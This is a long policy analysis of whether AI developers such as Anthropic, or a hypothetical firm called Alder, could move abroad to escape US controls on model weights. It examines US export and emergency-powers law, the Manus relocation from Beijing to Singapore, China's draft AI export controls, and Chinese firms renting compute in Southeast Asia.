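Smaller companies have moved to the United States for funding. Abbou told DW that the hardest problem for the 600 German AI companies in his association was paying for expansion, and that this was why so many of them went there. He represents those companies and has an interest in more European funding, so his complaint is predictable, but it is consistent with the large sums Anthropic and OpenAI have raised in the United States.

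### Money and data centres outside the United States

Changes in ownership and in the location of computing capacity could make developers more mobile. Foreign state funds already own parts of Anthropic. Singapore's GIC and the American firm Coatue led its February funding round, with MGX of Abu Dhabi among the co-leaders, and the Qatar Investment Authority had joined a round in September 2025. Computing capacity is also spreading. OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and the European Commission wants to build more capacity in the EU.

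The foreign funds would matter if American investors pulled out of Anthropic after it moved abroad. So far, the funds have invested in a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco, which suggests that they want a share of an American frontier developer and don't much mind where it is based. Four American investors, Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, led the most recent private round, which raised $65 billion in May (GIC, 2026).

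Using data centres abroad would weaken a developer's territorial tie to the United States, but only some of them would give it much independence. Many belong to American cloud companies or run on American chips, so a developer that trained in Abu Dhabi to avoid a US rule might still be subject to it through its supplier. Public funding for alternatives is also still small. The British government recently announced a state-backed research laboratory with £40 million, enough to pay for about half a day of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter.

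Leaving the United States would be much harder for Anthropic now than it would have been in 2023. The share of its revenue that comes through the three American cloud companies has quadrupled since then, and Anthropic has signed contracts that run into the 2040s.

Researchers founding a new company can choose its country more freely than an established developer can, because they have no existing shareholders or cloud contracts to constrain them. Abbou preferred a new laboratory in Europe, set up in collaboration with Anthropic, to the Mieves plan, as a way to keep Europeans from leaving for American firms. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI. The next such group could start its company in Paris or Toronto, but it would have to leave its old employer's weights behind and raise the money to train its own models.

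## Whether the US government could stop a developer from leaving

Commercial ties would make leaving expensive for a company like Anthropic, but if its leaders were angry enough, they might leave anyway. They would still need the US government to let the company go. No frontier developer has tested whether it would, so any answer depends on the statutes and on guesses about how a president would use them.

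Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has made the fullest argument that a developer would fail to leave. It published the argument in early 2026, after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs.

### The Redwood argument

According to Redwood, a company that wanted to escape American leverage altogether couldn't rely on an American cloud provider, because the government could order the provider to cut it off. The company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including the weights, out of the country. Redwood thinks the president could block all of these except the employees, and wouldn't need Congress to do it.

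The Export Administration Regulations cover the developer's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* defines the term to include taking an item out of the country "in any manner," so a company that ships its own servers to its own building in Dublin has exported them, even though it has sold nothing. The president could use his emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop the money and intellectual property from leaving, since a move abroad would almost certainly involve dealings with foreigners. Anyone who defied either law could go to prison.

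The company couldn't leave in secret either. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would need millions, and officials could easily watch the data centres that hold them. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Any bank, shipping firm or cloud provider that helped would also be breaking the law.

The remaining option is to abandon everything and start again abroad. Redwood expects that a company doing this would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead. The US could press chipmakers to refuse it new chips, and every bank that does business in America would have to turn it away. Its staff couldn't remember enough to make up for the lost files. If they smuggled the weights out, the company would have a highly capable model and no training run to explain it. The figures on computing, at least, support Redwood's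 view. In the March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht counted roughly 57,000 AI chips in the EU's entire public supercomputing programme, against about a million that Amazon was bringing online for Anthropic.

Redwood concludes that companies can't credibly use the threat of leaving to fend off regulation. It adds that a president could stop a company from leaving much more easily than he could nationalise it. The text of IEEPA, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, supports this. In an emergency, the president may freeze property, even while an investigation is under way. But he may confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from the foreigners he holds responsible.

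These arguments are convincing for a company that wants complete independence, but escaping a weight control takes much less. The developer has to get its weights, or the means of making them, to a place where publishing them is legal, and it may not mind depending on American suppliers for everything else. Suppose that Alder, the San Francisco developer that wants to publish its weights despite a US ban, is now willing to move more than its paperwork.

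### Moving Alder's incorporation and staff

Alder can probably become an Irish company before anyone stops it. The EAR treat a change in ownership of a certain kind of spacecraft as an export, but they have no such rule for AI companies. The president can block foreign takeovers on national-security grounds, though a holding company controlled by Alder's own American shareholders would probably not count as a foreign buyer. IEEPA is broader and could reach the deal, because the exchange of shares gives an Irish company an interest in Alder's property. The statute lets the president "nullify" or "void" a transaction as well as prevent it, so he could undo the deal after it closed if he had declared an emergency. He might not bother, since a new parent company alone would gain Alder little.

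The government has much less power over the engineers. IEEPA gives the president no power over "transactions ordinarily incident to travel", including a traveller's living expenses. An American can fly to Dublin, rent a flat and look for work.

She would need a licence for some kinds of work. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a section of the EAR (eCFR), applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are. Without a licence, they may not support foreign work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, on missiles in certain countries, or for the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Taking a job counts as support if the employee knows that the work may assist one of these projects. In October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China, but the list does not include training AI models.

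The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might be able to add a rule restricting Americans' work on AI. The 2018 statute behind the EAR requires the president to control what Americans do in specific fields, which BIS listed when it put the law into effect. These are mostly weapons and military intelligence, and don't include chipmaking. BIS extended the controls to chipmaking by reasoning that advanced chips could support weapons programmes, and it could reason the same way about a model that helps people design pathogens. But the chip rule exempts Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, unless the company is majority-owned from China or another embargoed country. If BIS copied that exemption, an AI rule would stop an American engineer from working at a Beijing laboratory but wouldn't affect Alder's staff in Dublin.

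The engineers would also bring what they know. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a release of technology, so an engineer could in principle have broken export law just by doing her job in another country. BIS dropped those words in 2016. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague still counts as a release, but few of the methods for training a language model are on the control list.

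### Moving the training runs

Alder rents its computers in Texas. LessWrong commenters discussing the Redwood Research essay pointed out that many AI companies also rent their computers, and that one could move to Europe and keep renting in America. Leicht expects the US government to cut off such a customer through export controls on remote access. The EAR would be an awkward tool for this, given BIS's own opinions on remote use, and the November 2026 rule on data centres wouldn't cover an Irish customer. IEEPA looks better suited. Alder's contract would be property in which an Irish company has an interest, and the president could forbid its American provider to honour it.

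Suppose Alder trains its next model in Ireland instead. BIS could put the company on the Entity List and, as it did with Huawei, extend the ban to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Redwood thinks a company in that position would have to find a whole new supply chain, which it calls "prohibitively difficult". This power works slowly, though, because chips already running in an Irish data centre would keep running, and they might last long enough for Alder to finish one more model.

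US law might not apply to that model. Because the Diffusion Rule's control on weights is gone, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to rely on the model's American content for jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), foreign technology is generally outside the EAR if controlled American technology makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for the most heavily restricted destinations. Weights and most training code are on no control list, so they wouldn't count, and Alder's total might be close to zero. A model that Alder trained from scratch in Dublin would then be outside the EAR until BIS wrote a new rule.

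### Publishing from Dublin

Weights that Alder has already trained in Texas, by contrast, stay subject to the EAR even in Dublin. But that only allows BIS to require a licence, and it generally doesn't for an unlisted item going to Ireland. Redwood claimed that taking intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but one LessWrong reader doubted this because weights had no export restrictions. The reader was half right while the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control was still on the books, and has been fully right since it was removed in November. Anyone drafting a ban on publication would presumably put weights back on the list, and until then a letter like the one Anthropic received in June could create a licence requirement within hours.

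Even a government response within hours may be too slow. Redwood's point about secrecy is strong for moving a million chips but weak for moving a file of model weights, which a handful of people can copy abroad overnight. Doing so before any licence requirement exists would break no export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still control what happens to the file next, but only if it acts before Alder's Dublin office uploads it.

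After that, the exclusion for published material would protect Alder unless BIS narrowed it, as it did for encryption code. Under a note in the regulations, that code is subject to the EAR in electronic form but not in a printed book. BIS could add a similar note about weights. Alder would then argue, as programmers did in the 1990s, that the government was licensing speech.

### What IEEPA leaves free

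A president who found the EAR too narrow might use IEEPA to block the upload. He would first have to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from outside the country. An American company's decision to leave looks like a domestic threat, but Redwood expects the courts to accept that powerful AI outside US control is a sufficient threat.

The US government might be able to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop a developer from leaving. OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 1702* counts 120 court decisions that apply this part of the act. The leading one is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president dispose of legal claims against Iran to end the hostage crisis. In February 2026, the Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs. Redwood argues that a ban on leaving is different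 because it is a prohibition, not a tax. That seems right, since the act includes the words "prevent or prohibit" and doesn't mention taxes.

The Berman Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Congress added this exception to IEEPA in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the export of information or informational materials, whatever the format or medium. The examples in the text include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds.

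Weights are information in the ordinary sense, and "regardless of format" is broad. But everything on Congress's list is something people read, watch or listen to, or a disc that holds such things, whereas people use weights to run a machine. Harvard Law Review considers Fable 5 and its answers arguably informational, and Legion LegalTech made the same argument in its lawsuit. The best precedent for a developer is from 2020, when federal judges blocked Trump's IEEPA orders against TikTok partly because the orders would have restricted the exchange of informational materials. However, TikTok's users were sharing videos, which fit the list much better than a model does.

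The amendment's protection has an exception for exports that the government controls under two sections of an older export statute, but Congress repealed both sections in 2018. If courts treat the 2018 export statute as their replacement, BIS could bring weights within IEEPA too by putting them on the control list. If the exception lapsed with the old sections, listing weights would not bring them within IEEPA.

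The Berman Amendment doesn't limit the 2018 statute that the EAR now rest on, so the government can still use the EAR to stop the weights themselves. It would want IEEPA mainly to block Alder's money and contracts, which are not information. But if the president froze the company's accounts to prevent an upload, Alder's lawyers would have a decent argument that this regulated information indirectly.

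### Free speech

The First Amendment limits Congress and BIS as well as the president. A licensing system requires people to get permission before they publish, and American courts view such prior restraints with great suspicion when they apply to speech. Scholars disagree about whether model weights are speech.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare disagrees. It treats language models as models of expressive activity and therefore as "pure speech", though it grants that this is contestable. On that view, a control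 on weights would have to survive strict scrutiny, which means the government would have to show that the control serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary.

The First Amendment might protect weights even though nobody can read them. A music file is also an unreadable string of numbers until a machine plays it, and the First Amendment protects music. But a music file contains a particular song that somebody wanted others to hear, and it is harder to identify the message in a set of weights. Rozenshtein probably has the stronger argument for now. Still, a government that wants its licensing system to last would be wise to follow Vagle's advice and include speech protections.

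Whoever is right, moving abroad would do little for Alder's case, and a developer with a good free-speech claim would do better to stay and sue. If weights are speech, Alder can publish them from San Francisco. If it became an Irish company, it would have to rely on the rights of its American employees and readers, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

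### Whether the government would act

Redwood compares the departure of a frontier company to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It expects front-page coverage, fear that other companies will follow, and pressure on the president to do something drastic. Readers objected that the same government was letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Redwood counts this as weak evidence against its view, for three reasons:

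- American companies profit from chip sales, and the profits stay in the country.
- Officials can defend the sales as a way to make the world rely on American technology.
- The government can stop selling chips later, but it can hardly make a company come back.

The June order on Anthropic's models supports Redwood's claims about the government's speed and willingness to act, but the order was short-lived, which suggests that such broad action is hard to sustain. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes a White House framework for frontier models as a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in October, and one of the open questions he lists is whether developers will be allowed to share models with foreign governments at all. If they are not, a developer would struggle even to negotiate with a possible host country.

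Redwood thinks the government would also block a move to an allied country. It cites American pressure on foreign banks to disclose US persons' holdings, threats to allies over chip controls, and the sanctions that made European companies stop trading with Iran. In these cases Washington controlled something the other side needed, such as access to dollars or chip technology. It would have the same leverage over Alder's banks and suppliers in Dublin, but very little over a website that already hosts the weights.

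### Leaving slowly, or leaving early

Redwood expects a backlash even if a company moves its employees and data centres abroad gradually. This is one of the weaker parts of its case, because the US government has so far treated American developers' laboratories and data centres abroad as ordinary business.

Leicht recommends this kind of gradual shift. He tells allied governments not to invite Anthropic publicly, because the company would have to refuse emphatically to avoid retaliation. Instead, he says, they should use tax breaks, government contracts and freedom to train on copyrighted material to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business. They should also let Washington set some limits on what moves. Leicht wants a hedge against bad American policy, not an exodus. Still, a developer that shifted this way for five years would already have a team and a stock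 of chips abroad when a control on model weights took effect.

The US government's AI Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn, would have slowed such a shift. Redwood describes it as requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) gives narrower terms. Companies from the United States or certain allied countries could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, instead of seeking permission for each. Holders had to keep 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and those allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. Those with US headquarters also had to keep 50 percent in the United States.

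The requirement applied only to companies that built data centres and wanted this permission. A developer that rented its computers could have trained all its models in Norway. A data-centre company that moved its headquarters from Seattle to London would even have escaped the 50 percent floor while keeping the permission and its other terms.

A young company can leave more easily, because the Redwood argument depends on the government paying attention, and the government doesn't watch a thirty-person company with no model worth controlling. If the company moves to Toronto and trains its first frontier model there, it has no weights in the US to smuggle out.

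Redwood accepts that staff can leave, but argues that they won't catch up without money, chips or their old employer's files. Its critics cite Mistral, a French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind staff, but the founders had worked in Paris, so the example is weak evidence about leaving the United States. One reader cited figures from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, which put venture investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. This funding gap is a serious handicap, but American funds can invest abroad, and young companies do sometimes overtake richer ones. If a company that had moved abroad did so, the United States could still try to cut off its access to chips and banking. It could not force the company to return, and if the company were Canadian, it would have to justify to Canada's government why it was sanctioning the company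 for publishing software.

### Powers in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands

An American developer that moved to another democracy might find that its new host also restricts technology transfers. South Korea keeps a list of "national core technologies" in fields such as memory chips, displays and batteries. A company that developed one with state research money needs the government's approval before transferring it abroad. A company that paid for the research itself must notify the government, which can forbid the transfer. Similar rules apply to foreign acquisitions of these companies. Unlike an American president using IEEPA, the South Korean government doesn't need to declare an emergency or find a foreign threat first.

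Taiwan goes further in restricting people. Since 2022, its National Security Act has set prison terms of up to 12 years for passing trade secrets in "national core key technologies", including advanced chipmaking, to China or other foreign powers. People who work on these technologies with substantial government funding also need permission to travel to mainland China. Congress has denied the US president this kind of power over travel under IEEPA. Taiwan's travel rule applies only to mainland China, so an engineer could still move to Dublin without that permission.

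The Netherlands had no law of this kind ready when it wanted one in 2025. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers need in huge numbers. On 30 September the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which no minister had used in this way before. He feared Nexperia's owner was moving technology and production out of Europe, and his order let him block decisions to relocate parts of the company. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the chief executive.

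The order was effective in Nijmegen. But Nexperia finished most of its chips at a plant in China, and within days the Chinese government stopped exports from there. Carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks.

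## Manus, the company that moved from China to Singapore

In July 2025 the AI company Manus moved its head office and key staff from Beijing to Singapore. Five months later it sold itself to the American company Meta, and in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the two companies to undo the sale. South Korea and Taiwan have laws for stopping a transfer before it happens, whereas China acted after Manus had moved and the sale had gone through. Manus was not a frontier developer and did not leave because of controls on model weights, so its case is useful mainly as an example of what a government can do to a company that has already left.

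### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, a Chinese entrepreneur, founded Manus in 2022. Its parent company was called Butterfly Effect. In March 2025 it launched an AI agent, a program that carries out a whole task with little human help. In a demonstration described in The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus*, the agent opened a file of job applications, scored each one against the user's criteria and ranked them. The agent ran on language models from Western companies, not one that Manus had trained, as Crellin (2026) explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

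In April 2025 the Silicon Valley investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued Manus at $500 million, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In July Manus laid off dozens of people in China, shut most of its operations there and made Singapore its global headquarters. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that month that the company was also hiring in California and Tokyo.

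KrASIA, relying on a Singapore newspaper, reported that Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, was still based in China in July, while Crellin writes that it re-incorporated in Singapore. Both may be right if the staff moved to Singapore before the company re-incorporated there.

By mid-December Manus was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. At the end of that month Meta bought it for about $2 billion, four times its value in April. Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership" and that Manus would close its remaining business in China.

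### Why Manus moved

Manus has said little about its reasons, but most of the pressure seems to have come from the US government. US rules bar most American investment in Chinese AI companies. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, mentions a report that the US Treasury was examining the funding round that Benchmark had joined. American funds could back a Singaporean company with less legal risk. KrASIA adds that customers and partners in the United States and Europe are wary of anything that looks like a "Chinese AI company". Chinese rules may have contributed too. According to Crellin, they limited start-ups' ability to send intellectual property and capital abroad.

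KrASIA also considers access to advanced chips a major factor, because the United States had tightened its controls on them in April 2025. Chip access would be a strong motive for a company that trains large models, but it is less convincing for Manus, which ran on other companies' models and needed far fewer chips of its own.

Manus moved to find investors, and it ended up finding a buyer. Model weights played no part in the move, because Manus had none to publish or export. A developer escaping a control on weights could upload them without selling the company, and its home government would then have no transaction to block.

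### The inquiry and the order

Nobody reported an official objection when Manus left Beijing. On 8 January 2026, less than two weeks after the sale, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the government would check whether the deal complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. The timing suggests that the American purchase provoked the government more than the move did.

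In March officials called two of the three founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, published a one-line decision to "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations" and require the parties to withdraw the deal. Meta replied that the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it did not contest the order.

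Undoing the sale took months because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team. By early July, Meta had cut them off from its internal data and told its own staff to stop using Manus for work (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition*). At the time, the founders were exploring a plan to raise about $1 billion from investors and buy the company back at the price Meta had paid.

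On 11 August Manus announced it would become independent again. It told users it would have to delete some data created since 29 December 2025, citing "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Users had until 24 August to download their work. By early September the original founders were running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

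The business doesn't seem to have suffered much. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that the parent company raised more than US$500 million in a funding round completed in October. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round. Annualised revenue had reportedly reached about $500 million by June, five times the figure at the time of the sale. Manus has considered incorporating a joint venture in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong stock-market listing, though not before 2027.

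### Why a Singapore company was still within reach

China had three kinds of power available, and the public record doesn't show exactly how they fitted together.

The order came from a foreign-investment review, in which a government decides whether foreigners may buy a business. Such a review was formally a poor fit for this deal, since an American company was buying one based in Singapore. The NDRC cited "laws and regulations" without naming any. In effect, it treated Manus as Chinese because its technology and people had come from China. Tolomia notes that Chinese regulators rarely reverse a deal that has already closed.

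Technology-export rules offered a second route. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok's Chinese parent, the commerce ministry added some AI technologies to the part that requires a licence. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* lists among them systems that use data analysis to choose what to show each person. That addition gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation software.

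Two lawyers quoted by Caixin thought the catalogue might also cover Manus. Jason Jia of Zhong Lun Law Firm pointed to how the agent learned users' preferences, but acknowledged that evidence would be a problem. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners argued that, even without an underlying model of its own, Manus had its own technology for planning tasks, calling other software and remembering earlier work. If any of this was on the restricted list, copying the code from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025 could itself have required an export licence, before Meta was involved. The government has published no finding on this. It was still investigating in July 2026, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

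The exit ban was the bluntest of the three. Gordon writes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving the country while it considers investigating them. The ban worked on Xiao and Ji because they were in China, where they had gone in answer to a summons. It is unclear what would have happened if they had refused, but founders who hope to visit relatives or do business in China again would find such a summons hard to ignore.

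Because IEEPA does not restrict travel, an American founder who had moved to Dublin could return to Washington for a meeting with less fear of being prevented from leaving.

Re-incorporating in Singapore put Manus under Singapore's company law, but China relied on where the founders came from and where they had written the code, which the move did not change. Meta's own interests may also have helped China. Chinese exporters spend heavily on advertising on Meta's social networks, even though these are blocked in China, so a long fight with Beijing could have cost Meta more than Manus was worth.

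### What Beijing could and could not get back

The order returned the company to its founders and removed it from American ownership. It also gave Beijing strong influence over who buys Manus next. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, three Chinese backers that had taken their money out when Meta bought the company, invested again in the October round.

No order could make Meta's engineers forget what they had learned from Manus, and deleting user data doesn't remove that knowledge. They worked alongside the Manus team for about eight months, and the two companies shared internal systems for roughly the first six. The Next Web observes that neither company has addressed what stayed behind. In August, Meta released its own agent product, Muse Code. There is no evidence that it contains anything from Manus, but the people who built it knew how a successful competitor had solved the same problems.

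Manus was an easy case in one respect, because its main asset was a working business with a team, a brand and paying customers, which Meta could not keep once it was taken away. Model weights, by contrast, can be copied. If Manus had trained a frontier model, Meta would have had a copy of the weights since December, and Beijing could have demanded that Meta delete it but could hardly have checked that Meta had. If Manus had published the weights from Singapore in the autumn of 2025, an order in April could not have recovered them.

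Manus was also easier to move than a frontier developer would be, because it had no large training cluster and no decade-long cloud contracts like Anthropic's. Gordon doubts that Manus was especially strategic, and suspects that Beijing acted because the company was so obviously "Singapore-washing", or re-registering a Chinese business in Singapore so that it no longer looks Chinese. If Beijing acted over a product built on foreign models, it would presumably go further to keep a laboratory that trains its own.

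### The draft controls of October 2026

Existing Chinese rules did not fit Manus well. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed new rules that would fit AI developers much better. These would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them related to AI and the rest to biomedicine and solar power.

The catalogue has a prohibited list and a restricted list, and companies need a licence to export anything on the restricted list. According to the state newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited list would include AI that generates malicious code, as well as the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The restricted list would include AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities and some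 methods of chip design. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the most capable systems as the target, and the ministry says that the great majority of AI technology would stay free to export.

Whether the controls apply depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. A ministry spokesman worked through the common cases in an interview that Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) wrote up for the state news agency Xinhua. For a model on the restricted list, the results are as follows:

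| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, an app, a website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model locally for use abroad | Needs a licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, with automatic approval available |
| Releases the technology as open source | Needs a licence, with automatic approval available |

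Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, is outside the controls altogether.

China's draft would control the transfer of a model but not the sale of API access to it. The US order against Anthropic in June, by contrast, cut off foreigners who only wanted to send prompts. Chinese developers earn money abroad by selling cheap access, so leaving it uncontrolled protects their business.

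The treatment of open weights is also generous, but a Chinese developer with a restricted model would have to apply before uploading the weights, while an American developer can rely on the US exclusion for published material without asking anyone. The spokesman promised almost immediate approval. Even so, the ministry would know about each release in advance, and it could later end automatic approval without a new law.

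The draft is milder than what officials had been discussing. In June and July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. One idea, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, was to restrict foreigners from downloading weights but let them use the models as a service. In May Chinese legal experts had suggested three tiers for open-source AI: a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release, or a restriction to domestic use, for the most sensitive frontier models. Beijing could return to these ideas if a Chinese open model became as worrying as Anthropic's Mythos.

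The ministries took comments on the revised catalogue until 15 November, and by early December there was no report that they had adopted it. One part has been in force since 16 October, when an announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) began requiring companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Companies must register when they sell the technology abroad or license it for use there, and also when the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.

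That last condition describes what Manus did. A Chinese laboratory with listed technology that now makes a Singapore company its parent would have to register this with the ministry first. Officials could then open an inquiry before the deal closes, while they could still stop it, although registration is not a request for permission. Once the catalogue takes effect, the same step could need a licence. The draft also covers methods of training large models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), and engineers know those methods from memory.

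### Other Chinese-founded companies

Manus followed other companies with Chinese origins to Singapore. TikTok set up its international headquarters there while it faced a possible ban in the United States, and the clothing retailer Shein became a Singaporean company before it tried to list its shares in New York. Gordon judges that neither got what it wanted, because TikTok faced the ban anyway and Shein had not listed anywhere as of April 2026. Both were trying to satisfy Washington, though, so their difficulties are weak evidence of whether a company can escape Beijing's control.

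The Straits Times reports that by July 2026 the Chinese government was investigating several other AI start-ups that had left China, besides Manus, over whether they had broken export-control law by moving. Its sources did not name them, and it is not known whether any has gone back. Manus has partly returned, since Chinese investment firms now finance it and it may form a Chinese joint venture, but there is no report that its head office has left Singapore.

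The best-known Chinese model developers have stayed. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which both publish weights, completed the new registration within about a week of the October announcement. MiniMax's registration covers open publication and licensing abroad for some recent models and some it has yet to release, ifeng reports. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster reported the news and said companies could continue "with their commercialization efforts as usual", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. State media had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring. This is still the closest thing so far to a test of how leading developers respond to a control that covers their weights, and both registered. But approval within days gives them little reason to leave, so the case doesn't show whether they would leave if they were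 refused.

Chinese companies that stay have trouble getting American investment and the best American chips, although some get round the chip shortage by training their models in data centres abroad. Beijing is also tightening its own controls. Gordon cites an April report that it was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American money, and that it had already warned ByteDance and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. A headline in The Straits Times refers to travel curbs on leading AI staff at private firms, which would extend to employees the kind of restriction imposed on two of Manus's founders.

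Gordon expects some Chinese founders to avoid the problem by setting up abroad from the start. Citing TikTok's troubles, KrASIA argued in 2025 that relocating early is easier than breaking up a company under pressure. A founder who starts development in Singapore exports nothing from China, and Beijing has no Chinese company to review.

China has since made even this less certain. According to Tolomia, rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026 give regulators a wider basis for blocking or reversing deals that involve technology, data or talent of Chinese origin, wherever the company is incorporated. Talent is the broadest of these terms. If officials read it literally, it could cover a company in Toronto whose only connection with China is that its engineers grew up there. The rules would be harder to enforce if the founders had no business in China and did not intend to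 go back.

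## Chinese companies that train their models abroad

Unlike Manus, Alibaba, ByteDance and several other Chinese developers kept their head offices and staff in China and moved only their training runs, to rented computers in Singapore and Malaysia. They did this to use American chips that US rules kept them from buying. Because they were avoiding a foreign government's control on hardware rather than their own government's control on weights, they are poor evidence about whether developers would defy a home government. But their case gives the most evidence of how easily a training run can move and how far the US government can restrict it after it moves.

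### Renting in Singapore and Malaysia

According to news reports, a local company owns the data centre, and the Chinese developer rents computing time there, trains its model, and brings the finished weights home.

Chinese developers need American chips because their own industry can't supply enough computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. When the US government tightened its chip controls in 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and others turned to data centres in Southeast Asia.

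Chinese companies training models abroad rented chips instead of buying them because of a US export rule. According to *Enforcement pause has limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a US licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company takes delivery. Without a licence, ByteDance could not have filled its own building in Malaysia with Nvidia's best chips, but a Malaysian operator could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance.

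No reliable public total exists for what Chinese companies rent. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that they dominate Southeast Asia's rental market. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. American technology companies are also investing heavily in the region, so that figure is at best an upper limit on what Chinese companies rent there.

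*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, and was the largest open-weight model released up to then, according to *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (James, 2026).

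It isn't clear how much K3 depended on training abroad. The US government says that Moonshot rented time on foreign clouds and also bought systems containing Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). James interprets Moonshot's own disclosures as suggesting that it used weaker Nvidia chips made for export, plus chips from a second supplier it did not name. These accounts could all be true of different stages of the work.

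### Why renting was lawful

US export controls on chips applied when someone shipped or transferred them. BIS's old advisory opinions on remote use, which counted against the June order on Anthropic, also covered rented computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Wiley Rein. A customer in Beijing who rented a cluster in Johor received the results of a calculation, and the chips stayed in Johor.

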